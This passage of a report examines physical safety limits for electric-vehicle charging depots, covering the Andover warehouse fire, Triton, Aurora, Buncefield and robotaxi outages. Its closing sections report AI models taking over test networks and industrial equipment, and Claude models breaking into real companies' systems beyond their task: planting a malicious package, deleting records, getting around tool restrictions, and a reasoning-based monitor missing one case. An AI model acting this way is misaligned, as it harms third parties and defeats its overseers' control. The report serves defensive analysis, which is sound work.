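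The main cost is in safety assessment, because an error in software that controls a high-voltage contactor could be dangerous. Adding a sensor to a car without one would be much harder, because it would require altering a sealed high-voltage unit and having the car approved again. The researchers therefore think adding a sensor is realistic only for new designs. They also want the charging standards to require the check.

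This fix combines software security with a physical check. A false message cannot change the sensor's reading, but firmware still makes the comparison, so anyone who could replace the firmware could remove the check. An interlock that kept the contactor open until a separate circuit detected the right voltage would not have this weakness.

### Why encryption alone does not cure this

The *HotWire* project page reports that 88 per cent of public charging stations don't encrypt their communication with vehicles. Encrypting and authenticating these messages would not ensure that they were true. A charger with a broken voltage sensor could still send a false reading over a secure connection. So could a charger under an intruder's control, because it would still have a valid certificate.

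The paper first credits the newest edition of ISO 15118, which requires encryption and certificates, with eliminating forced discharge. But it later concludes that even this edition cannot prevent forced discharge if the car relies on an authenticated message instead of its own sensors. The later conclusion is more accurate. Certificates would stop an impostor that had none, but the car also needs its own measurement to protect it from a genuine charger that sends false data.

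Depots can apply the same principle to load management. In the Zero Day Initiative's tests, one charger reported far less current than it was drawing. If several chargers did this, load-management software that added up their reports would underestimate the site's total. A separate meter on their supply cable would show the difference, and a breaker on that cable would respond to the actual current.

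### The Andover warehouse fire

An overheating charger can ruin one cable or a whole building, depending on what surrounds it. On 5 February 2019, an accidental fire began at a charging point in the online grocer Ocado's robotic warehouse in Andover, England. Investigators traced it to an electrical fault, and their published findings do not mention an intruder or a software error.

#### A building without aisles

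Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes the warehouse, which stored groceries in two grids, one chilled and one at room temperature. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots moved across the top and picked out the goods.

In an ordinary warehouse, forklift aisles separate the racks, which slows a fire and lets people reach it. The Andover grids had no aisles, and their designers had not intended people to enter them. The building also had no openings high up.

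The authority said there were over 500 robots in July 2019 and over 1,000 in September. Both figures may be right, because The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reported that the building had 1,110 robots, about 600 of them in the area where the fire took hold.

#### The first hour

Ocado's cameras recorded arcing, an electric current jumping through the air, at 01:41 while a robot was charging. The fault in the charging unit set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019).

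The building had a detection system that sampled the air for early signs of fire, but it did not work as designed. An engineer noticed the fire at 02:15, after it had burned for 34 minutes. Ocado's engineers tried to put it out themselves and did not call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26.

Staff then turned off the sprinklers for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the arcing began.

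The delay mattered because Ocado's insurers had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, and nobody had called any.

#### Four days of burning

Ocado at first believed that firefighters had contained the fire in one corner of the room-temperature grid. The fire spread that night, and part of the roof collapsed, according to Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019).

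Firefighters could not reach the centre of the fire inside the densely packed grid. They tried hoses, foam and an ultra-high-pressure water lance, but none worked. Six other fire services came to help, and more than 300 firefighters were there at the fire's height. Some told The Times that robots kept moving around the grid while crews fought the fire.

The fire also threatened the neighbourhood, because the warehouse contained a three-tonne cylinder of toxic ammonia that might have exploded. About 100 residents had to leave their homes, and the authorities set up a 500-metre exclusion zone. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation, but no Ocado staff were hurt. The fire burned for four days and destroyed the building.

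### The losses

Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) reports that the Andover fire cost £111.8 million, including written-off assets. The fire destroyed £96.9 million of property and equipment and £5.5 million of stock, according to Logistics Matters' *Ocado sees losses balloon due to Andover fire*. Ocado had received £74 million from insurance by the end of its 2019 financial year.

Ocado's Andover warehouse had processed more than 30,000 orders a week before the fire. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reported that Ocado lost about a tenth of its sales capacity, plus a further tenth it had expected to grow into, and planned to cut 400 jobs. Its retail sales still grew by 10.3 per cent that year because other warehouses kept working.

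The public also paid some of the cost. Hampshire's fire service spent £132,107 fighting the fire and could not recover this from Ocado or its insurers, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado Andover fire unprecedented within the UK*. The fire authority provided another £164,000 for a review. Ocado has since rebuilt the warehouse.

### Whether Ocado could have saved the building

According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the review concluded that firefighters could not have prevented the total loss, given the factors that had let the fire grow. BAFSA, a sprinkler industry trade body, argues that the fire could have stayed small for many hours if staff had left the sprinklers on.

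These positions are compatible, because the authority was judging what firefighters could do after the delay and the sprinkler shutdown. Both organisations also had an interest in the answer, since the authority was assessing its own firefighters and BAFSA promotes sprinklers. The fire's growth during the five-minute shutdown supports BAFSA's argument, but the fire had burned for 45 minutes before the sprinklers first came on. It may have been too deep in the grid for the sprinklers to control even without the interruption.

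#### Ocado's design changes

Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, since the lids served no practical purpose. A charger can still arc, but there is no longer a lid for the arc to ignite. This is close to elimination, the most effective kind of remedy in Wright and Sachs' ranking.

The company also added smoke detectors near likely sources of fire and planned to fit its room-temperature grids with heat sensors, which its chilled grids already had. Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire* quotes the company as saying it had used the first-generation charging units only at Andover. This suggests Ocado considered its other warehouses less exposed to the same fault, but it does not establish that the unit's design was to blame.

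#### The 2021 fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started another fire. Euronews (2021) reported that about 800 staff left the building before the London Fire Brigade arrived with 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the warehouse's storage grid, and the warehouse resumed filling orders the following week.

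Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) credits the company's measures for containing fires, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review. The very different outcomes of the two fires give this claim some support. But the fires had different causes and happened in different buildings, and the sprinklers at Erith also came on, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new equipment from that of a better response by staff.

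### How harm spreads in a shared site

At Andover, a fault at one charging point led to the loss of hundreds of robots because they all depended on the same grid, building and detection system. The fire could spread without shared software. Buying several brands of charger or segmenting the operator's network would not have stopped it, because neither measure puts distance between the machines.

A software failure that overheated a charger could start the same kind of fire, and fire walls and sprinklers would work equally well against it. But physical protection that doesn't rely on software can still depend on people. Staff at Andover meant no harm when they turned off the sprinklers by hand. A depot's managers would therefore need to decide in advance who may turn the sprinklers off, and when.

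An open-air robotaxi depot is safer than the Andover warehouse in some ways, because heat and smoke can escape and firefighters can walk between the rows. An indoor or multi-storey depot has fewer of these advantages. But cars have large batteries wherever they are parked. The four in the *HotWire* tests held 60 to 77 kilowatt-hours each, so 50 similar cars could store more than 3,000 kilowatt-hours in one place. Electric buses charging in long rows create a similar problem.

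### Fire protection in a depot

According to Exponent, space and thermal barriers between a battery's cells can keep one failed cell from igniting the rest. But in some early electric scooters and bicycles, designs that had looked sound in theory failed, and fire spread rapidly through the whole battery. Exponent therefore recommends testing in realistic conditions, including confined spaces.

If 50 cars charge in one unbroken block at a depot, a spreading fire could reach all of them. Fire walls or wide enough gaps could divide the cars into five groups of ten, so that a fire confined to one group would destroy at most ten cars. How wide the gaps need to be depends on how much heat burning vehicles give off, which designers would need to measure in fire tests.

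These groups would work best if they matched the electrical groups in the earlier depot example, so that staff could cut power to a burning group without stopping the others. The main switchgear also needs its own fire protection, because losing it would stop the whole site even if only a few cars had burned.

The Andover fire is a reason to use more than one kind of fire detection. Smoke detectors near each group could back up a system that covers the whole building, and a temperature sensor on each charging cable could respond before anything caught fire. If the sensor opened the charger's contactor directly, it could cut power to an overheating cable even when the charger was reporting a normal current. An alarm that called the fire service automatically would prevent a delay like the half-hour at Andover between discovery and the first call, but only if the detectors worked.

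Driverless cars, unlike those in an ordinary car park, can drive themselves away from a fire. This may save them, but they could block the fire engines or hit someone in the smoke. If they all stop instead, firefighters can move safely, but undamaged cars remain next to burning ones. The right choice may change during the fire, so the fire crew should be able to stop every vehicle, even if the depot has lost its power and network.

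## How independent physical limits are, and what they cost

A limit protects against bad software only if that software cannot change it, and much modern protective equipment contains a computer. Older electromechanical relays have moving parts, and an intruder would need physical access to tamper with them. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (about 2013) explains that networked equipment became popular partly because staff can monitor and control it remotely, which saves money. An intruder can use the same connection. *Cyber security of digital substations* (2026) says the idea that control networks are naturally insulated from attack is outdated, because so many now allow remote access. The relays that an intruder disabled in Poland were on such a network.

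### The Triton intrusion

In 2017 an intruder broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such a system is a set of controllers, separate from the ordinary ones, that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Malware called Triton gave the intruder complete remote control of the safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes this as the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

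The safety system still worked, but only because the malicious software, Triton, contained errors. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down safely, which led investigators to the intruder.

The safety controllers were separate devices, but the security company Dragos found that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against best practice, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. A key switch on the controller was also in the "program" position, which allows changes to its software. Supporters of physical limits can fairly say that the plant already had a suitable one and wasn't using it, but such a switch protects the controller only if the plant has a reliable routine for keeping it locked.

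The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected controller in June 2018, but older ones were still in use when the FBI issued its warning in 2022. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, and one-way gateways that let data out but no commands in. It also advises companies to audit the physical keys and display an alarm whenever a switch is in the "program" position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gave similar advice about the alarm and told operators to remove and secure the key.

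Key switches came up again in July 2026, after intruders attacked water utilities in at least seven American states. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advises utilities to keep the switches in the "run" position, which blocks unauthorised changes to a controller's program, settings and firmware. Staff should check the program first, because turning the key also locks in any changes an intruder has already made.

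### The Aurora test

In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory's Aurora Generator Test wrecked a diesel generator by misusing the breakers that connected it to the grid. Breakers normally protect machinery, but the test showed that an intruder who controls them remotely could use them to destroy a generator. According to Power Magazine, the test's planners had not disabled any of the usual protective equipment. That equipment reacted too slowly to prevent the damage.

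The main remedy was a hardware device, installed between a substation and its customers, that detects the dangerous condition and disconnects the machinery in time. NERC first notified the industry in June 2007. It later issued detailed recommendations and asked companies to report their progress every six months until they had dealt with the problem, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Issues AURORA Vulnerability Guidelines*. But it did not require anyone to install the device.

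Only two utilities were doing so by about 2013. All four authors of the Power Magazine article that reports this worked for those utilities or supported their projects, so they were hardly neutral. They identify a plausible obstacle, which is that fitting the device could have brought a substation under stricter cybersecurity rules and so penalised the utility for adding protection.

### Limits that had stopped working

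Physical limits can also fail without an intruder. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. The tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch to stop the filling if the level got too high, according to *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded.

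The switch at Buncefield had its own sensor, as a good physical limit should. But it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, and the supplier had not said so, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). The gauge had stuck repeatedly since August, so the depot was relying on the switch more than its staff probably realised.

Four days later, the reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overflowed and collapsed. Backup probes near the rim should have stopped the pumps when the water reached them. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, employees had raised the probes so high that the water never touched them, in order to keep the plant running at full capacity. The backup also depended partly on software, which required signals from two probes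 before it stopped the pumps.

### A test of independence

These cases add two conditions for an independent limit to the earlier three: a local key or switch, and regular testing. A depot's owner could check all five conditions.

| What to check | Reason |
|---|---|
| The limit has its own sensor | A stuck or false reading cannot then mislead the charger's controls and the limit at the same time |
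| It does not need the charger's power supply | Otherwise one electrical failure could disable both the controls and the protection |
| Nobody can change its settings remotely | An intruder or a mistaken agent could otherwise raise the limit before exceeding it |
| Changes require a local key or switch | Someone has to visit each site, so one command cannot alter thousands of limits |
| Staff test it regularly | A limit that has failed may look normal until the day it has to work |

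Testing should cover everything from the sensor to the breaker and confirm that the limit is still set as its designers intended. This check would have exposed the raised probes at Taum Sauk. Testing a fuse would destroy it, so staff would check its rating and rely on the manufacturer's tests of sample fuses.

A relay that accepts new settings over a network fails the third check. The owner could disable that function and still let the relay send its readings out through a one-way gateway. Equipment that fails a check may still be worth having, but it should not be the only thing preventing a fire.

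### False trips

Staff at Taum Sauk raised the probes because shutdowns cost money. False trips, in which protection cuts the power when nothing is wrong, make people more likely to bypass a limit or never install it.

There was a dispute of this kind over the Aurora devices. A 2011 study commissioned by the utility Dominion concluded that they tended to misoperate when the grid's frequency was abnormal, and several utilities cited it when they declined to install them. In Control Global's *Latest Aurora information*, Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Power Magazine article, replies that the study tested the devices in conditions they were never meant to handle and that other relays already cover.

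This reply is incomplete because, although a device need not protect against every disturbance, it must not trip wrongly during one, when losing more equipment would do the grid the most harm. Weiss also points to laboratory tests in which the devices posed no undue risk, and to trials at working plants where they monitored conditions but could not cut the power. Such trials are a sensible way to count false trips before relying on a device, and charging companies could run them too.

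Designers can reduce false trips by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real overload and a 1 per cent chance of signalling one when the load is safe. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real overload | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | About 2% |
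| Two sensors, both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the chance of missing a real danger. Using three sensors keeps both errors rare but costs more. These estimates don't hold if one cause affects every sensor, as happened when staff raised the probes at Taum Sauk.

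A fleet would see false trips often even if they were rare at each charger. If each charger had one every ten years, a company with 2,500 chargers would have 250 a year, or about five a week. Supporters of physical limits can answer that ordinary faults already cause far more trouble. If each charger handled five sessions a day and 15 per cent failed, as in the European data described earlier, the company would have nearly 700,000 failed sessions a year. The comparison is less reassuring for a main breaker, where one false trip stops the whole depot.

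### Lost capacity and retrofitting

A hard-wired limit also prevents some safe charging. With the 60-kilowatt limit from the earlier depot example, adding 40 kilowatt-hours to a car takes 40 minutes instead of 20. The fleet loses most from this delay when the depot is quiet and has plenty of spare power. A shared limit on a group of chargers lets one car use power its neighbours don't need, but the whole group loses power if its breaker opens.

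Published costs for retrofitting chargers are scarce, but the Aurora devices offer a rough comparison at less than a few thousand dollars each. Power Magazine estimates that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 of them, and a large one with 12,000 substations would need 1,000 to 24,000. At an assumed $3,000 each, the small utility would pay at most $240,000 and the large one at most $72 million, before installation. The magazine compares the cost of protection with the cost of stopping a large industrial plant, which can exceed $1 million a day.

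At the same price, fitting one device at each of 50 depots would cost $150,000, which is in the same range as the £200,000 a year that Britain's government expects each large load controller to spend on extra security. Fitting one to each of 2,500 chargers would cost $7.5 million, although a simple current limiter should be much cheaper than substation equipment. Installation would add labour and downtime, and modified chargers might need new safety approval.

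It therefore makes sense to retrofit whole sites first and build per-charger limits into new models. But a site device would not protect an individual charger's cable, so older chargers would keep that weakness until someone modified or replaced them.

### Two-way power and flexible charging

Some vehicles can feed power back to the grid, which makes limits harder to design. A 50-kilowatt charger that switches from charging a car to drawing power from it changes the grid's load by 100 kilowatts, even though the current never exceeds its limit in either direction. A converter that passes power only into the car would halve the possible change, but the fleet would lose whatever it could earn by supplying power to the grid.

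Physical limits can also conflict with charging that responds quickly to the grid's needs. A fixed timer circuit could make each charger increase its power slowly, and no firmware update could remove it. But like the random delay in Britain's rules, it would not suit chargers that help steady the grid's frequency. The timer also could not slow the drop in power when charging stops, because a charger must be able to cut power at once in an emergency.

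Supporters could reply that a fleet doesn't need every charger to respond quickly. It could leave the timer out of a small, known group and use only those chargers for fast grid services. The grid operator would then have to prepare for a sudden rise in demand from only that group, but would still have to prepare for the whole fleet to stop charging suddenly.

### Many sites within their own limits

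A fuse limits the current at one point. If each site *i* has a physical limit *Lᵢ*, the total load of *n* sites can still reach

*L₁* + *L₂* + … + *Lₙ*.

If the grid can safely absorb a sudden rise of *C*, local limits guarantee safety only when this sum is at most *C*. Two-way chargers make the possible change even larger.

Suppose a fleet has 150 depots of 4 megawatts each, or 600 megawatts in total, and the grid can absorb a sudden rise in demand of 300 megawatts. Physical limits could guarantee that the fleet stays within that amount only by holding every depot to 2 megawatts at all times, even when most of the others were idle. Software could share the 300 megawatts more efficiently, but the limit would then depend on a network and would no longer be physical.

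When several sites draw power through the same cable or transformer, a protective relay there can respond to their combined current, so physical protection works well for a neighbourhood. A national fleet's depots share no such cable or transformer, so a relay could measure their total load only by communicating with distant sites.

Fuses also can't prevent a sudden drop in demand, because they only stop a charger from drawing too much power and can't keep it charging when its software stops it. The disturbances in Virginia were losses of demand, so even perfect current limits at every data centre would not have prevented them.

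### Whether a cap on commands can be physical

The remaining option is to limit how much load any one system can control. Grid operators already hold reserves to cover the loss of their largest power station. If no charging system could change demand by more than that station's output, a single intrusion or mistaken schedule would disturb the frequency about as much as an event operators already plan for. Local lines need a lower cap, and in the German simulations 50 megawatts per segment was low enough.

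Britain's 300-megawatt threshold does not do this. It brings security duties but lets a company control as much load as it likes.

The cap could be partly physical, since a system connected to 100 megawatts of one-way chargers cannot move more than that. A regulator could limit the capacity connected to each system and require a company that wanted more to build a separate system. A key switch at each depot could determine which system controlled the chargers, so nobody could remotely transfer hundreds of depots to one system.

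A one-way gateway would be stricter. The depot could report its load to the company but accept no commands, and staff would set the charging schedule on site. That might suit buses that return at the same time every night, but it would work much less well for robotaxis, which come and go with demand.

As with segmentation, separate systems could still share a faulty program or a bad update, which no switch can prevent, so the cap must partly be a rule about how companies organise their systems.

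Supporters would still count removing a connection as a physical measure, because an intruder cannot send commands through a connection that no longer exists. Idaho National Laboratory bases its consequence-driven method on this idea. The laboratory assumes that a skilled and determined intruder will get in. Because nobody can fix every weakness, it looks for digital connections to remove or restrict. In a project with a natural gas company, its team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets.

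Charging might allow a similar saving, since 20 operators control more than half of Germany's public charging capacity. But the laboratory is promoting its own method and gives no measured reduction in risk. The saving would also be smaller if those operators shared suppliers, because the suppliers' connections would need the same treatment.

### When the safe state is dangerous

Physical limits usually work by switching something off, which helps only if shutting it down is safe, and at water utilities it often isn't. The intrusions of July 2026 caused flooding at some utilities and a loss of pressure at others, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. According to the FBI and EPA, the damage depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand, and the agencies recommend practicing this regularly.

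Switching off one charger is nearly always harmless. Switching off a depot can strand its vehicles, and can also endanger staff if the same breaker supplies the fire alarms, ventilation and lighting, so those need their own circuits. Switching off thousands of chargers at once can push up the grid's voltage and frequency. A driverless car that meets its safety standards when it stops may still block a junction, as stalled robotaxis have done.

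The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies apply this concern to AI in industrial control in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They ask operators to make sure AI systems can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Operators should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and decide in advance how poor its performance must get before ordinary controls take over. The agencies also advise limiting direct control by AI without a human involved, because trouble can escalate before staff notice. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the details to each industry.

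A depot that lost its scheduling agent could fall back on a fixed timetable. It would also need a rule for chargers that lose contact with the central system, and each simple option has a drawback.

| What the chargers do | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No charger can overheat | Cars go uncharged, and many sites may drop off the grid together |
| Continue as before | The load does not jump | A harmful command stays in force |
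| Fall to a fixed low power | Cars still charge slowly | The load may still drop sharply if many sites do it together |

The best answer for supporters of physical limits is generally the last option, a low limit on charging power, with the reduction made gradually. At 10 kilowatts, a car with a 70-kilowatt-hour battery would charge fully in about seven hours, and 50 of these cars would draw only half a megawatt. A hard-wired circuit could enforce the limit, with a timer to spread the reduction over several minutes.

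A charger would need two separate responses, because an overheating cable can't safely be left powered for several minutes. The charger would reduce its power gradually if it lost contact, but cut it off at once if it detected a dangerous temperature or current. These emergency cut-offs could still disturb the grid if thousands of chargers detected the same apparent danger, but cables rarely overheat at the same time unless software has pushed them all past their limits. A hard-wired cap on each charger's current would prevent software from doing that, leaving the emergency cut-off to handle isolated faults.

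## Whether AI agents and fleets change the risk

Much of the danger from shared charging equipment has little to do with AI. A simple timer could start thousands of chargers at once, and the data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid together because of equipment that did little more than count voltage dips. AI agents could increase the danger in three ways. Machines that run the same software may fail together, a single false instruction or stolen login may misdirect all of them, and an AI system may break into equipment or go beyond its instructions while running it.

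### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state regulator about the outage, Waymo (2026) said its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote assistant, a person who advises cars over the network, to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait for an answer, which usually comes quickly.

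This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than the assistants could handle them, and some cars stood still at junctions on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops for ordinary traffic. Only 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some stopped repeatedly. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote after a city hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after at least 63.

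Even so, a few badly placed cars did harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, the local news site The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it worked badly here because hundreds of cars met the same unfamiliar condition and relied on the same small group of people. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and had helped only cars in San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars.

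### Human approval as a bottleneck

A backlog of this kind can build up within minutes. Suppose a fleet's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises the number to 60, the assistants answer four times as many requests as usual, but the backlog still grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting and blocking the streets, and the last of them will wait another 10 minutes.

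Agents that run chargers could cause the same problem. The repair system Cherifi describes refers a case to a person when the AI is unsure. A network with 500 incidents a day has one about every three minutes, which a small team can handle. A faulty update that confused the agents at 10,000 stations could produce thousands of referrals within an hour. Human approval is a good safeguard against separate mistakes, but like the N-1 rule, it depends on few things going wrong at once.

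Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less help. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying the company can now communicate with the whole fleet, so cars at dark traffic lights need not contact an assistant at all. This removes the bottleneck, but one mistaken message could make every car in a region less cautious.

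The blackout also affected the depots. Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 pm, before the backlog developed, because some of its facilities had lost power. If all 829 cars had later plugged in at once at 60 kilowatts each, they would have needed about 50 megawatts, more than 12 average depots can supply together. Many cars would have had to queue, so the fleet might have taken much longer to recover than the grid did.

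### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars.

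Police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation was still under way. That could mean a software error in the cars, a fault in the central system or a lost connection, each of which would need a different remedy. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, so one fleet's failure can also affect its competitors.

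A fire set off the San Francisco stoppage, and the Wuhan police did not report an attack. The two incidents are good evidence that robotaxi fleets can fail as a group without an intruder, but much weaker evidence of danger to a grid. A hundred cars charging at 60 kilowatts each draw 6 megawatts, and about 5,000 would be needed to reach Britain's planned 300-megawatt threshold. For now, the harm from a stalled fleet is mainly blocked roads and lost transport.

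### Misdirected charging

An intruder might cause trouble without touching a charger, by misleading the software that recommends where cars should charge. *Remedying Cross-Domain EV Cyber Risk* (Hale, 2026) describes research led by Bu Siqi at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which found that false information in charging navigation systems could send many cars to one station in a short time. This might cause a local power cut. Navigation systems are less well protected than a utility's control network.

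The researchers propose watching for abnormal prices and traffic data, better protecting the communication links, and detecting unusual patterns in the recommendations, because each recommendation may seem reasonable by itself.

A station's maximum power draw limits the harm. A site like the Los Angeles depot cannot draw more than about 3.5 megawatts however many cars arrive, and the remaining cars have to wait. A local power cut is plausible only if the neighbourhood's lines or transformer cannot carry that load on top of everything else they supply.

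Robotaxis may be more exposed than private cars in that they generally go where the fleet's dispatch software sends them, while a driver who sees a long queue can go somewhere else. The software could also overcrowd a depot without any attack, for example by sending every car to the one with the cheapest electricity. But a fleet operator knows where all its cars are going and can cap the number heading for each depot, which a navigation service for private drivers cannot do.

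### Flaws and access shared by a whole model

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a flaw in the wireless set-up system of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots checked identities poorly and relied on secret keys built into their software. An attacker within radio range could take full control of one robot, and the attack could then spread to others nearby. Remedies include separate keys for each robot, divided networks and a plan for taking the whole fleet out of service.

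This flaw is less dangerous than one in a central system because an attacker must be within radio range and so could not reach a country's robots from one place. Recorded Future also sells security intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Still, the case shows why a fleet of one model is vulnerable, since a single flaw might force the owner of 100 identical robots to withdraw all of them until the manufacturer repairs it.

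Manufacturers can have similar reach without exploiting a security flaw. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and another from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It found that Yutong could connect to its bus remotely for updates and diagnostics, including to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have stopped the bus or made it unusable. The VDL bus had no equivalent system for remote updates.

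Ruter was testing what the connection made possible and had not caught anyone misusing it. Many manufacturers keep such a connection so they can fix software quickly, and without it a fleet might run flawed software for longer. Ruter proposed remedies including stricter requirements for new buses and a delay so it could inspect updates before they reached the vehicles. A depot owner could ask its charger suppliers for the same measures.

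The robots and buses would have had these weaknesses even with people steering them. But a driverless fleet has nobody on board to notice a strange instruction and ignore it.

### AI systems as intruders

Breaking into a well-protected network used to take skilled people. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do it alone. In its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Despite its name, the network did not represent a power company.

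Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results by model.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold out much longer. In April 2026, a model had only just completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

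Several conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Defenders could make a big difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by a security company, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent at evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The British institute's later result shows that strong security settings alone may not stop the same model, but it doesn't show how well the model would do against people watching for it.

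Tests on industrial equipment are closer to charging. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack goals the consulting firm set them in a laboratory, and moved a robot arm within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the laboratory was isolated and that the models adapted when blocked. In one test they got from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, and a laboratory is simpler than a working plant, but the equipment was unfamiliar to the models.

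The reported results did not involve chargers or depots, but they matter for charging because many chargers are far less secure than the British test network. Contestants have repeatedly broken into chargers through familiar kinds of mistake, and someone with a capable model may now need less skill to find those mistakes. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, CISA thinks AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If that is right, the defences already recommended for chargers still work, but operators have less time to put them in place.

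Even with a capable AI model, an intruder attempting a load-altering attack still needs control of enough chargers with cars plugged in, and may need detailed information about the grid. The model could analyse that information faster than a person, but would first have to obtain it.

### Agents that go beyond their task

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records.

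Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to coordinate with other agents or hide their actions. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

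Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target of their exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. The runs made the same mistake without communicating, and scheduling agents running on one model at many depots might do the same.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it wrongly classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. A program that reviewed a depot agent's explanations could make a similar mistake, while a separate meter on the supply cable would still show the true load.

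Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

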